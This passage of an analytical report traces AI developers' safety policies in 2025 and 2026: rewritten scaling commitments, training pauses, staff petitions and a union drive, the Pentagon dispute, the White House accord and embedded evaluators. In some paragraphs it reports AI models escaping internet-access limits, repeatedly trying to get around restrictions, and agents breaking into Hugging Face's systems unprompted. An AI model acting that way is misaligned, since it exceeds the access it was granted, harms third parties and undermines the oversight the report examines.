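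That leaves out a close race with at least one careless competitor, where keeping a promise to stop would require the greatest sacrifice. Both promises also depend on the definition of "highly capable". In February this meant a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. The July version instead requires either that AI could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that AI progress had doubled in speed, plausibly because of automation. METR's finding that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled sounds close to the second condition, but Anthropic itself decides whether its models meet the definition.

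Anthropic replaced the old promise with new disclosure duties. It must publish a risk report every three to six months and explain why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the dangers. If it relies heavily on the argument that competitors would create much of the danger anyway, its board and the Trust must approve the report. Outsiders must review any report that covers highly capable models and leaves out important information. These duties are more demanding than the old ones in some ways, but Anthropic can meet all of them and keep training models.

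### Anthropic's reasons and its critics

Anthropic cited a collective action problem as its reason. It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The company also told Business Insider it was responding to "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. One executive said unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

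This partly fits the prisoner's dilemma, but in Gan's three-lab scenario, one lab slowing down alone still cut the risk of catastrophe by about a quarter. It is harder to test whether a paused company would lose its influence over safety research. Anthropic conceded that the situation it feared had not yet arisen.

Critics mostly objected that Anthropic had let people believe the promise was firm. In a comment on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a LessWrong post about the rewrite, one critic recalled Anthropic employees saying on more than a dozen occasions that the policy was a binding commitment. The employees had contrasted it with vaguer promises and told the critic to hold Anthropic to it. If that account is right, the policy had already earned Anthropic some trust that the company would not have gained if the exceptions had been obvious.

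The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments. Some no longer gave any weight to safety promises from AI companies. Many now expected Anthropic to make some effort on safety, but nothing that would interfere much with its business. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, were more sympathetic because they preferred a company that is honest about its limits to one that makes promises it won't keep. But they worried that competitors would use Anthropic's policy change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

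The rewrite is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitments, which Anthropic signed. Signatories promised not to continue development above their own thresholds if safeguards fell short, and the commitments made no exception for careless rivals. Anthropic could reply that it had only changed its thresholds, which the Seoul text let each company set, but that would show that the promise to stop had bound companies very little.

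### The same exception at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

In its December 2023 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI committed not to release a model if its risk was still "high" after safeguards, and not to develop it further if the risk was "critical". In April 2025, OpenAI added an exception, writing that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

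Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. When it revised the framework in February 2025, it warned that its adoption of the framework might depend on whether organisations "across the field adopt similar protocols". In September 2025 it extended the framework to models that might interfere with people's attempts to control them and to some large-scale uses inside the company.

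| Developer and version | What lets it relax | What it must do first |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | A rival reaches a dangerous level without equivalent safeguards | Acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Confirm it, announce the change, show that overall risk doesn't meaningfully rise, and stay more protective than the rival |
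| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Other organisations don't adopt similar protocols | Nothing specific |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Nothing needed, because the strictest measures are only recommendations | Explain its reasoning in a risk report |

OpenAI's exception is the most careful of these, because it requires OpenAI to stay safer than the rival that triggered it. But suppose the least careful developer has safeguards rated 2 out of 10 and OpenAI drops from 8 to 3. A third developer with a similar exception could then cite two lax competitors instead of one. Every developer could follow the rules and still end up with weak safeguards. OpenAI's duty to show that overall risk doesn't rise is meant to prevent this, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met that duty.

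In September 2026, Altman said that this generation of policies had focused on releasing finished models and paid too little attention to dangers during development, according to Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. By then, OpenAI had begun to write safety cases, which are explicit arguments that an activity is safe enough, before reinforcement learning runs that it expected to make a model much more capable.

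### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI soon had to act on one of those safety cases. On 20 September, a model in training got around limits on its internet access, which the safety case had assumed it could not do. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models and any use of them that involved tools. It would resume once it had confirmed the fix and tested the system further, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*. About a week later, it also halted the rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

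This was OpenAI's second pause in development in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. In July the company suspended internal use of an experimental model that kept trying to get around its restrictions, then resumed limited use after fixing the weaknesses (NDTV Profit, *AI Breaking Free?*). It also disclosed that month that its AI had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that by mid-August OpenAI had paused its frontier training and moved resources to safety.

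OpenAI tied the September pause to conditions instead of a date. In its November essay, OpenAI wrote that the pause came "at a real competitive cost", but didn't say how long it lasted or quantify that cost. Readers therefore can't tell from the essay whether OpenAI gave up days or months of progress.

Anthropic has been more specific about its delay. It is postponing the pre-training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, and will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its security by January, according to UA.News. It is also moving more than 100 further employees to safety and related work, and is training sensitive models on isolated computers. Six weeks is nearly half the lead Raschka measured over the best open model, although smaller experiments will make up some of the lost time.

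Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that Anthropic has also introduced a 14-day wait after training any model that advances the frontier, during which it won't use the model for research on making future models more capable. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, the company has also paused the general release of new advanced models. Amodei wrote of "costly delays" in launching models internally and commercially, but Scripps News doesn't say how costly. It also reports that Anthropic had kept releasing models in recent months, including updates to its best ones.

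Anthropic's fall in value doesn't help to measure the cost, because AI shares in general were falling too. The company was worth $2 trillion on 19 November, its first day of trading, and about $1.3 trillion after the announcement.

OpenAI paused after failures in its own systems, and it had its own reasons to stop because another break-in could have brought lawsuits, lost customers and regulation. Similarly, the chemical industry's Responsible Care program reduced accidents at members' own plants but not pollution. OpenAI's pauses are good evidence that a developer will stop after an embarrassing failure, but weaker evidence that it will stop for a danger that falls mostly on others.

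Anthropic's delay is better evidence of restraint, because Amodei said that no incident had prompted it. It also counts against the prediction that the company would do nothing to interfere with its business. Investors had bought $81 billion of its shares eleven days earlier and presumably wanted the next model sooner. But Amodei was asking Congress for new laws in the same essay, so the delay was useful publicity for his case. In February, as Semafor noted, he had suggested that no AI company could slow down alone without regulation. Anthropic's six-week delay on its own shows that this was too strong, at least for short delays.

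In the years when Anthropic's policy contained a general promise to pause, the company never had to use it. Nine months after removing the promise, it delayed a flagship model. Developers can evidently show restraint without a written promise, but competitors then can't predict when a pause will come or how long it will last, which makes it hard for them to join in.

### Are conditional promises an escape or a start?

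Promises to publish and test survive better than promises to stop, mainly because they burden the company less. A risk report takes staff time and may embarrass the company, while a pause gives rivals a chance to catch up. Publishing is also easier to check, since anyone can see that a document is missing. But a company can publish something that outsiders can't verify. OpenAI has agreed to publish its models' perplexity, but Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that the figures come from the company's internal code.

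Conditional promises could reduce what a developer loses by stopping, but the 2025 exceptions don't, because they only let a developer relax its precautions when a rival is careless. In its 2026 policy, Anthropic does promise to be stricter when its competitors are careful. That is closer to what the assurance game requires, but the promise would rarely apply.

Suppose Anthropic has four close competitors, and each independently has an 80% chance of showing strong evidence that it is careful. All four will do so only 41% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). In the other 59% of cases, at least one will not, which frees Anthropic from the promise. A promise that depended on only two named competitors would apply 64% of the time. It would protect less of the industry, but it would give careful developers a reason to begin.

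The larger weakness is that each developer judges for itself whether its rivals have met the condition, with little information and a strong interest in the answer. OpenAI complained in November that it was making safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards". Yet Diario TI reported that OpenAI's own proposal for shared limits named nobody to verify them and set no penalty for breaking them. If an independent evaluator could declare the condition met, a developer could no longer use doubts about its rivals as an excuse. OpenAI and Anthropic have both agreed to admit embedded evaluators, although Mowshowitz argues that these evaluators have had less access than employees.

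For now, these clauses mostly give companies a way out of their promises, because a company that wants to keep going can nearly always find a careless rival. They could still be a realistic start for joint rules if they named the rivals, let an outsider judge whether the condition was met, and required a specific action. Anthropic's waiting period could work this way. Anthropic waits 14 days on its own, while Amodei wants a law that would make every developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build its successor. Anthropic could promise to wait 60 days as soon as an outside evaluator confirmed that OpenAI and Google were doing the same.

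## Pressure from AI company staff

Developers can rewrite their safety policies without asking outsiders, but they depend on researchers to train their models. This gives staff some of the leverage that unions used in the coalfields and the garment trade. In 2026, staff at several leading developers petitioned, organised and resigned over military contracts and the speed of AI progress, though so far they have won much less than those unions did.

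### Why researchers have bargaining power, and why it may fade

Few people know how to train the most capable models, and AI companies compete hard to hire them. Some researchers can command billion-dollar pay packages, as Lovely notes in *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak*. According to *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026), Google DeepMind worries so much about losing researchers that it has had no layoffs in years. Replacements are also slow to train, because the models may have changed by the time a new researcher has settled in.

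AI company staff can put pressure on their employers because those employers are rivals, even though workers with few possible employers are usually in a weak position. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team for controlling superintelligent AI, resigned in May 2024 and joined Anthropic the same month. A move like that hurts the old employer because it loses a researcher and a competitor gains one.

A researcher who leaves one developer to build models at another does little to slow the industry. A strike at one developer, like a pause by one developer, leaves the others free to carry on. To win a rule for the whole industry, staff would probably have to act at several companies at once, as the cloakmakers did.

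High pay makes organising harder. Only 3.7% of American workers in computing and mathematical jobs belong to a union, compared with about 10% in other industries, according to Steinhorn. Many also own shares in their employer, so a rule that slowed the company down could cost them money.

Researchers' leverage may not last, because they are building systems that could replace them. According to Axios, Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's internal code. Organisers at DeepMind told Steinhorn they want a union in place before companies can claim researchers are replaceable.

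Staff leverage may not decline steadily. While people still choose the experiments and check the results, a researcher who directs dozens of AI agents holds up more work by stopping than one without agents. Once AI can also do the choosing and checking, a strike would do little to slow development, at a time when slowing it might matter most. Anthropic's July definition of a "highly capable" model covers roughly this level of capability.

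### Google's pledge on weapons

In 2018, thousands of Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI, and some resigned. Google let the contract lapse in 2019. It also pledged not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms, according to Mint's *Why Google DeepMind workers in UK are trying to unionise*.

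The protest changed what Google did, but it didn't stop Maven. Lovely notes that the software company Palantir took over the work. Maven has reportedly helped with targeting in the 2026 Iran war, according to Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech*.

DeepMind's staff also had an older promise to rely on. To buy the company in 2014, Google agreed that militaries would never use DeepMind's technology and that an independent ethics board would govern any artificial general intelligence it built. According to Lovely, the board met once, in 2015.

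Google became less tolerant of protest. In April 2024 it fired about 28 people after sit-ins against Project Nimbus, a cloud contract with the Israeli government. Campaigners put the eventual total at about 50, according to HR News' *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza*. Google said everyone it fired had disrupted its offices, but some of the fired workers denied doing so.

In February 2025, Google removed the weapons pledge. Demis Hassabis denied that this was a compromise to keep pursuing artificial general intelligence, and pointed to growing geopolitical uncertainty. In April 2026, the company agreed to let the Pentagon use its models in classified work for "any lawful government purpose". Truthout's *Google AI Workers in UK Launch Union Campaign* reports that more than 600 employees signed a letter against such work, but that Google went ahead and said it was "proud" to support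 national security.

The Pentagon's agreements with Google and other companies reportedly rule out domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". But the companies have no right to veto the government's decisions about how to use their AI, according to Engadget's *Google's Pentagon AI deal reportedly drove the DeepMind team to unionize*, so the limits depend on the Pentagon choosing to follow them.

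The 2026 petition may have failed because it had hundreds of signatures instead of thousands. The firings of 2024 had also shown staff that they could lose their jobs for protesting. Google's commercial position had changed too. In 2018 it risked losing one contract, while in 2026 its rivals were accepting the same terms and the government had just punished a company that refused them.

### The Pentagon dispute as a test of a common limit

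That company, Anthropic, would not let the Pentagon use Claude without guarantees against domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. According to a leaked memo by Amodei that Lovely quotes, the Pentagon offered near the end of the talks to accept Anthropic's existing terms if the company deleted a phrase about "analysis of bulk acquired data". Amodei wrote that this phrase covered exactly the kind of surveillance that worried Anthropic most, and the company refused.

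In late February President Trump ordered government agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. In March the government declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the government bar contractors from using Claude. Lovely says it had previously been used only for companies tied to foreign adversaries. By May, OpenAI, Google, SpaceX, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia and the start-up Reflection had agreed to "any lawful use".

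Staff at rival companies had tried to maintain common limits on the use of AI. Nearly 1,000 Google employees and more than 100 OpenAI employees signed a letter opposing the use of their companies' models for domestic mass surveillance and for killing people without human oversight. Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind research engineer who later resigned, thought most colleagues there agreed with Anthropic's limits but were more divided about military work in general.

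The conditions for a common limit were fairly good, because the limit was narrow, left most military business untouched and had support from staff at several companies. If every leading developer had insisted on it, the Pentagon would have had to accept the guarantees, use weaker models or try to force a company to comply. Once some developers accepted the Pentagon's terms, it could do without the one that refused. A safety standard will be hard to sustain if a powerful customer dislikes it and can reward the developers who drop it.

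An agreement among the companies to refuse might also have broken antitrust law. In 1990 the Supreme Court ruled against a group of Washington lawyers who had jointly refused court-appointed cases until the city raised their fees. But American law largely exempts unions from antitrust claims when they pursue their members' interests without combining with employers. Staff at rival developers could therefore jointly refuse certain work with less antitrust risk than their employers would face for jointly refusing a customer.

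Anthropic challenged the penalty in two courts. In August, a federal court in California ruled that one of the two designations was invalid and was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's public statements. In late September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026). The majority found it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory push updates to it, and also cited tasks Claude had reportedly refused to do for the government.

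A safety standard might require a developer to be able to correct or restrict a model after a customer starts using it. The court treated much the same ability as a reason to regard the supplier as a risk, so its reasoning could create problems for safety standards well beyond this dispute.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the government "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, Morse predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s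 Case Next?*, 2026). The September ruling stands until the full court agrees to a rehearing.

### The union drive at Google DeepMind

DeepMind's London staff responded to the Pentagon deal by trying to form a union. On 5 May 2026 the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite asked Google to recognise them as the staff's representatives. The CWU's members at DeepMind had backed the move by 98%. This was not a vote of all DeepMind employees (Fortune, 2026), although many reports described it as a vote to unionise.

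The organisers want Google to stop the US and Israeli militaries from using its AI and to restore the old weapons pledge. They also want an independent ethics body, and they want individual employees to have the right to refuse work on moral grounds.

Google staff seeking union recognition have discussed holding a "research strike" if the company ignores them. They would stop work likely to improve important products such as Gemini, Google's main AI model. "We would discuss doing a research strike," one employee told The National (*Google workers demand union recognition over AI for Israeli military*, 2026). Existing services would keep running, so customers might notice nothing for months, but Google would notice sooner if Gemini began to fall behind its rivals.

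A research strike would in effect be a slowdown imposed by staff, but it could be legally risky. British law generally protects a strike only if workers have a dispute with their own employer that is mainly about employment matters, such as pay or the allocation of work. A strike for the right to refuse military projects would probably meet this requirement better than a strike to cancel a contract. The law doesn't protect sympathy strikes either, so DeepMind staff would have trouble striking in support of workers at Anthropic or OpenAI.

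Google declined to recognise the unions voluntarily but agreed to talks through a public mediation body, according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). The talks failed, and on 12 November the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the tribunal that can order an employer to recognise a union. A CWU official said management had treated the talks as "an administrative box-ticking exercise", while Google said it had acted in good faith throughout, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026).

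To get started, the unions need at least 10% of the workers concerned to be members already, according to the British government's guidance, *Statutory Recognition*. That is 120 people if the group numbers 1,200. If the committee then orders a ballot, the unions need a majority of those voting, which would be 351 if 700 people vote. If they lose, they generally can't apply again for the same group for three years.

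Steinhorn reported that the ballot had not yet taken place as of 1 December. The 98% vote is a poor guide to the result, because people who have joined a union are much more likely to want one. In November, British staff at the video game company Rockstar voted 75.3% against recognition, on a turnout of 93.2%, according to Inquisitr's *Rockstar Games' U.K. staff vote 75.3% against union recognition* (2026). Rockstar's staff were voting mainly on pay and conditions, so DeepMind's could easily vote differently.

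If the unions win, they would gain a legal right to bargain over pay, hours and holidays. Google already argues that staff can't use this right to negotiate over which contracts it accepts or which technologies it builds. The guidance supports Google's position, although the company could agree to discuss other subjects.

| Demand | Would Google have to bargain over it? | What could make it enforceable |
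|---|---|---|
| Better pay, hours or holidays | Yes | A term in each employee's contract |
| A right to refuse work on moral grounds | No | A term in each employee's contract, if Google agreed |
| An independent ethics body | No | An agreement that states it is legally binding |
| An end to military contracts | No | The same, though Google would also have to get out of its existing contracts |

Even on pay, the law can only require Google to negotiate, not to agree. A collective agreement in Britain is legally binding only if it says so in writing, but terms that become part of an employee's own contract are binding. The right to refuse work is therefore probably the most realistic of the ethical demands. Google would have to excuse an employee who objects, but could still give the work to someone else. DeepMind also has about a dozen offices in North America and the rest of Europe, where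 a British union would have no right to bargain.

A recognised union would still have influence that a petition lacks. It could ask about military work at every meeting, support staff who refused to do it, and organise a strike over pay, which would also show Google how much it depends on its researchers. The Hollywood unions won their AI terms in negotiations that also covered pay and health insurance.

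### The "Pacing the Frontier" statement

The statement of 28 July 2026 asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing AI development. It did not ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many signatories, said they didn't want a pause (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

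*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list from the day of publication, shows 1,134 signatories. Of these, 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. Nearly a quarter signed anonymously. The total later reached 1,324, according to Willison.

Nearly half the signatories worked for Anthropic, which had already called for a way to coordinate a pause. Far fewer worked for Google and Meta, even though those companies employ many more people. An agreement to slow down would need those companies too, so how the signatures are spread across companies matters more than the total.

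Many of the people who would have to carry out a slowdown also signed. Besides Amodei and Pachocki, they included OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety, Anca Dragan. According to Axios, Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording. The statement is therefore better evidence that staff and some executives agreed, and that executives saw value in saying so through their staff, than that staff were pressuring management.

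In early September the New York State Assembly published the call for a joint pacing framework, which came from the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Amodei's essay on pacing and the White House accord came later that month.

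The order of events doesn't show that the statement caused any of this. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in only a week before the statement. The breach alarmed staff, executives and politicians at the same time, so it could have produced both the signatures and the policies that followed. Altman said the breach forced OpenAI to pause training.

The effect of staff pressure is easiest to identify when executives wanted something else. Google's retreat from Maven in 2018 is the best example, because the company gave up a contract it had chosen to take, although bad publicity may also have contributed. Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms is much less informative, because Amodei shared his employees' concerns and might have refused without pressure from them. Failed protests are also hard to interpret. Google kept its Pentagon deal in 2026, but outsiders don't know whether it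 would have accepted looser terms if its staff had not protested.

### Leaving or staying to organise

Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had signed the July statement, resigned in September. Coxon warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81*. Public attention to AI risk surged. On 8 October the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio published an essay, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, urging others to resign too.

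An employee who resigns to give a warning deprives the developer of scarce skills and can speak more freely. The warning also carries more weight because the employee gave up a well-paid job to make it. But a single resignation slows a large company very little, and attention fades.

If only the most worried people leave, those who remain will also be less inclined to object. Suppose 30 of a company's 100 researchers would support a strike over safety. If ten of those 30 resign and their ten replacements have the same mix of views as the original staff, three of the replacements would support a strike, and total support would fall from 30 to 23. It would fall further if people who agree to join after a public resignation are less worried than average.

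Employees can put far more pressure on a company by threatening to leave together than by leaving individually. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days. Those employees had jobs waiting for them and valuable shares to protect, and they were demanding the return of a popular chief executive. Staff who threatened to leave to demand a safety rule would probably find it harder to get as many colleagues to join them, particularly if the rule reduced the value of their shares.

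Liguori tried both approaches. A colleague who was leaving DeepMind on ethical grounds put her in touch with the union organisers, and she stayed for another year to help them. She resigned in October over Google's military work. "We should have gone on strike this year," she said afterwards, according to HR News. Her experience suggests that the two approaches can support each other, since she began organising through a colleague who was leaving.

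Her resignation also helped win a small change. DeepMind's contracts barred some British researchers from criticising the company for life. Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist, formally objected to this clause in September but said nothing changed. He resigned in October, and he and Liguori made the clause public on 21 October. Nine days later, a Google executive told staff that the company would not enforce it against people who left. By 3 November, Google had removed the lifetime restriction from new employees' contracts, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*.

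This is the clearest recent case of staff pressure changing a company's policy, because the same objection had achieved nothing until it was raised outside the company. Press coverage and protests by current employees probably also contributed. Google gave up little by making the change, since it has kept the military contracts that led both researchers to resign.

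## The 2026 company talks and the White House accord

Only executives can commit an AI developer to an agreement with another developer, though staff can petition, strike or resign. In the second half of 2026, the heads of the leading American developers endorsed a standards body, called for slower progress and signed a safety accord at the White House. By early December they had promised outside checks on their safety controls but had not agreed on any limit to how fast they could advance.

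### From a break-in to a three-step plan

In July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had told them to. Amodei later acknowledged that nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents that behaved as badly could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

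The same month, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a body to test the most advanced models before release. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* reports that the US government had recently shown it could take a leading model off the market overnight when it shut off Anthropic's Fable 5, and that the industry wanted a more orderly process. AI companies would pay for the body, the government would back it, and independent technical experts would hold most of its board seats.

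Under Hassabis's plan, developers would at first volunteer their models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. Start-ups and universities would be exempt. The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI endorsed the idea within a day. Hassabis wanted the body running by the end of the year.

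Amodei liked the general direction of Hassabis's plan but not its design. In June he had argued for a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, with the legal power to block unsafe models. Both plans include a power to stop a release, but Amodei's would give it to the government from the start, while Hassabis's would introduce it only after a voluntary period of unspecified length.

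On 12 September, Amodei published his essay on pacing. He gave two reasons for slowing down: the July incident, and the growing role of AI in building the next generation of AI, which had sped up progress sharply since about the summer. He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about how a dangerous one might behave. Today's models can teach them a great deal, so he believes that an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three steps:

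1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each developer gives a team of them ongoing access. The team checks whether the developer keeps its safety commitments, reports incidents and helps assess how it trains its models.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law would otherwise get in the way.
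3. **Global coordination.** The United States and its allies seek agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step that day. The second needs its rivals' consent and probably an antitrust waiver, and the third needs the Chinese government's consent. Amodei wrote that the steps don't have to happen strictly in order.

The essay that Altman, Musk and Hassabis quickly endorsed contained no figures for how much to slow down, so each could have had a different pace in mind. Altman specifically promised that OpenAI, too, would admit embedded evaluators with employee-level access.

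### A standards body without a regulator

On 15 September, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The three companies tentatively named it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and considered several well-known people to run it, Stan reported, citing The Information. The body would set standards for testing models before release and reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors. The companies had not said what it could do to a member that broke its rules.

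The companies originally wanted federal oversight for the body, as Hassabis had proposed in July. A draft executive order would have provided it, but stalled because it didn't win enough support inside the Trump administration. The companies then went ahead with a private version that lacked most of what gives FINRA, which it was modeled on, its power.

Even a body that can't impose penalties could be useful. If every developer reported incidents in the same form, each could learn from the others' failures. Amodei says that other companies, including Anthropic, have had incidents similar to OpenAI's but less severe. Certifying auditors would be even more valuable, because developers now choose their own. But if the three largest developers control the certifier, they can decide who audits them.

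The Authority probably hasn't launched yet. Reports in September differed on how far along the plan was, and The Straits Times described the companies both as working to create a body and as only exploring one. The companies hoped to open it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to Stan. In November, Altman suggested that developers discuss a common measure of progress, citing their promise under the White House accord to develop shared standards, as Mowshowitz recounts in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. If the Authority had been running, it would have been the obvious place for that discussion.

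### The accord of 29 September

Five days after The Information's report, Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times lists the six as Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The text is one page long and calls for four layers of control in each company:

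- **Internal controls** monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, particularly on cyberattacks and on biological and chemical threats. They should also keep models from breaking into other systems.
- **An internal team** checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- **An independent outside auditor or evaluator** assesses the same controls.
- **An independent committee of the board** receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company acts on them.

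Banks arrange their own controls similarly, with one group managing a risk, another checking that group, and auditors reporting to the board. But a bank also has a regulator that can intervene if they all fail. The accord has no equivalent, and it neither appoints a common auditor nor specifies a single way to test models, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out.

The accord also does not define an acceptable level of risk. An auditor might find that a company's monitoring works and has detected a dangerous tendency in a new model. The company is supposed to resolve the problem, but it decides what counts as a problem and when it has been resolved. The signatories promised to meet regularly and develop common standards, which could eventually fill this gap. They also accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to The Western Journal's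 *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution". Basu (2026) summed up its terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*: press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". The terms did not include slowing down, which Amodei, Altman, Hassabis and Musk had all endorsed seventeen days earlier.

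On 3 December, officials from Trump's AI task force met representatives of the six companies and set dates for parts of the accord. The dates come from the White House statement reported by CNA (2026).

| Date | What the companies agreed | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety | Whether the company names its auditor |
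| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for putting internal controls in place | Whether the announcement appears |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Only what the company publishes |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have an independent board committee review compliance | Only what the company publishes |

The auditors will arrive up to a month before the standards they are supposed to check. Those standards are internal, so each of the six companies could set a different minimum. The companies also said only that they would "aim" to hold the board review, which is probably the most important of the four because directors can overrule a chief executive.

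The accord is still a joint pledge by the three tests of bindingness. Nobody can enforce it, and a company that breaks or leaves it risks little beyond its reputation.

A company that displeased Trump could face government penalties as well as damage to its reputation. His administration had already penalised Anthropic over the Pentagon dispute, so executives had reason to take a promise to him seriously. But the threat of a president's displeasure is a poor way to enforce a safety standard, because he may forgive a breach by a company he likes and punish a careful company for something else. Trump also said he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety, but he didn't explain what it would do.

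The dates make the accord somewhat stronger. A company that had done nothing could say in October that it was working on it, but in January anyone will be able to ask for the name of its auditor. Anthropic and OpenAI already had outside evaluators when they agreed to the December deadline, so the deadline is a better test of signatories that hadn't yet brought any in.

### What embedded evaluators can see

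Embedded evaluators can notice things that nobody thought to show them, whereas an ordinary auditor usually sees only what the company hands over. Anthropic compares them to the resident examiners that regulators station inside the largest banks to spot risks before they affect the public, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

The comparison leaves out that an AI developer picks its evaluators and can end the arrangement, while a bank doesn't choose its examiners, who report to an agency that can order the bank to change. An evaluator by itself can do no more than publish its findings, so the right to publish matters nearly as much as access.

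Anthropic and OpenAI both resisted giving evaluators that right. In mid-October, Reuters reported that the two companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared trade secrets would leak. Anthropic then became more open in its negotiations, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six people from METR had company computers, office space and internal access.

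Anthropic is building three tiers of access for evaluators. Those in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can require them to remove certain details. METR was the only evaluator in the top tier, which adds employee-like access. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, was in the lowest tier, where it reviewed the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

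OpenAI signed agreements with the evaluators Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz describes Apollo's terms in the most detail.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people, for four months |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Selected models, training data, test results, monitoring records and researchers |
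| Explicit limits | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Information relevant to the agreed assessment |
| Publication | Anthropic can't block it | Two reports |
| Redactions | Narrow categories set in advance, which METR may publicly dispute | Confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable |

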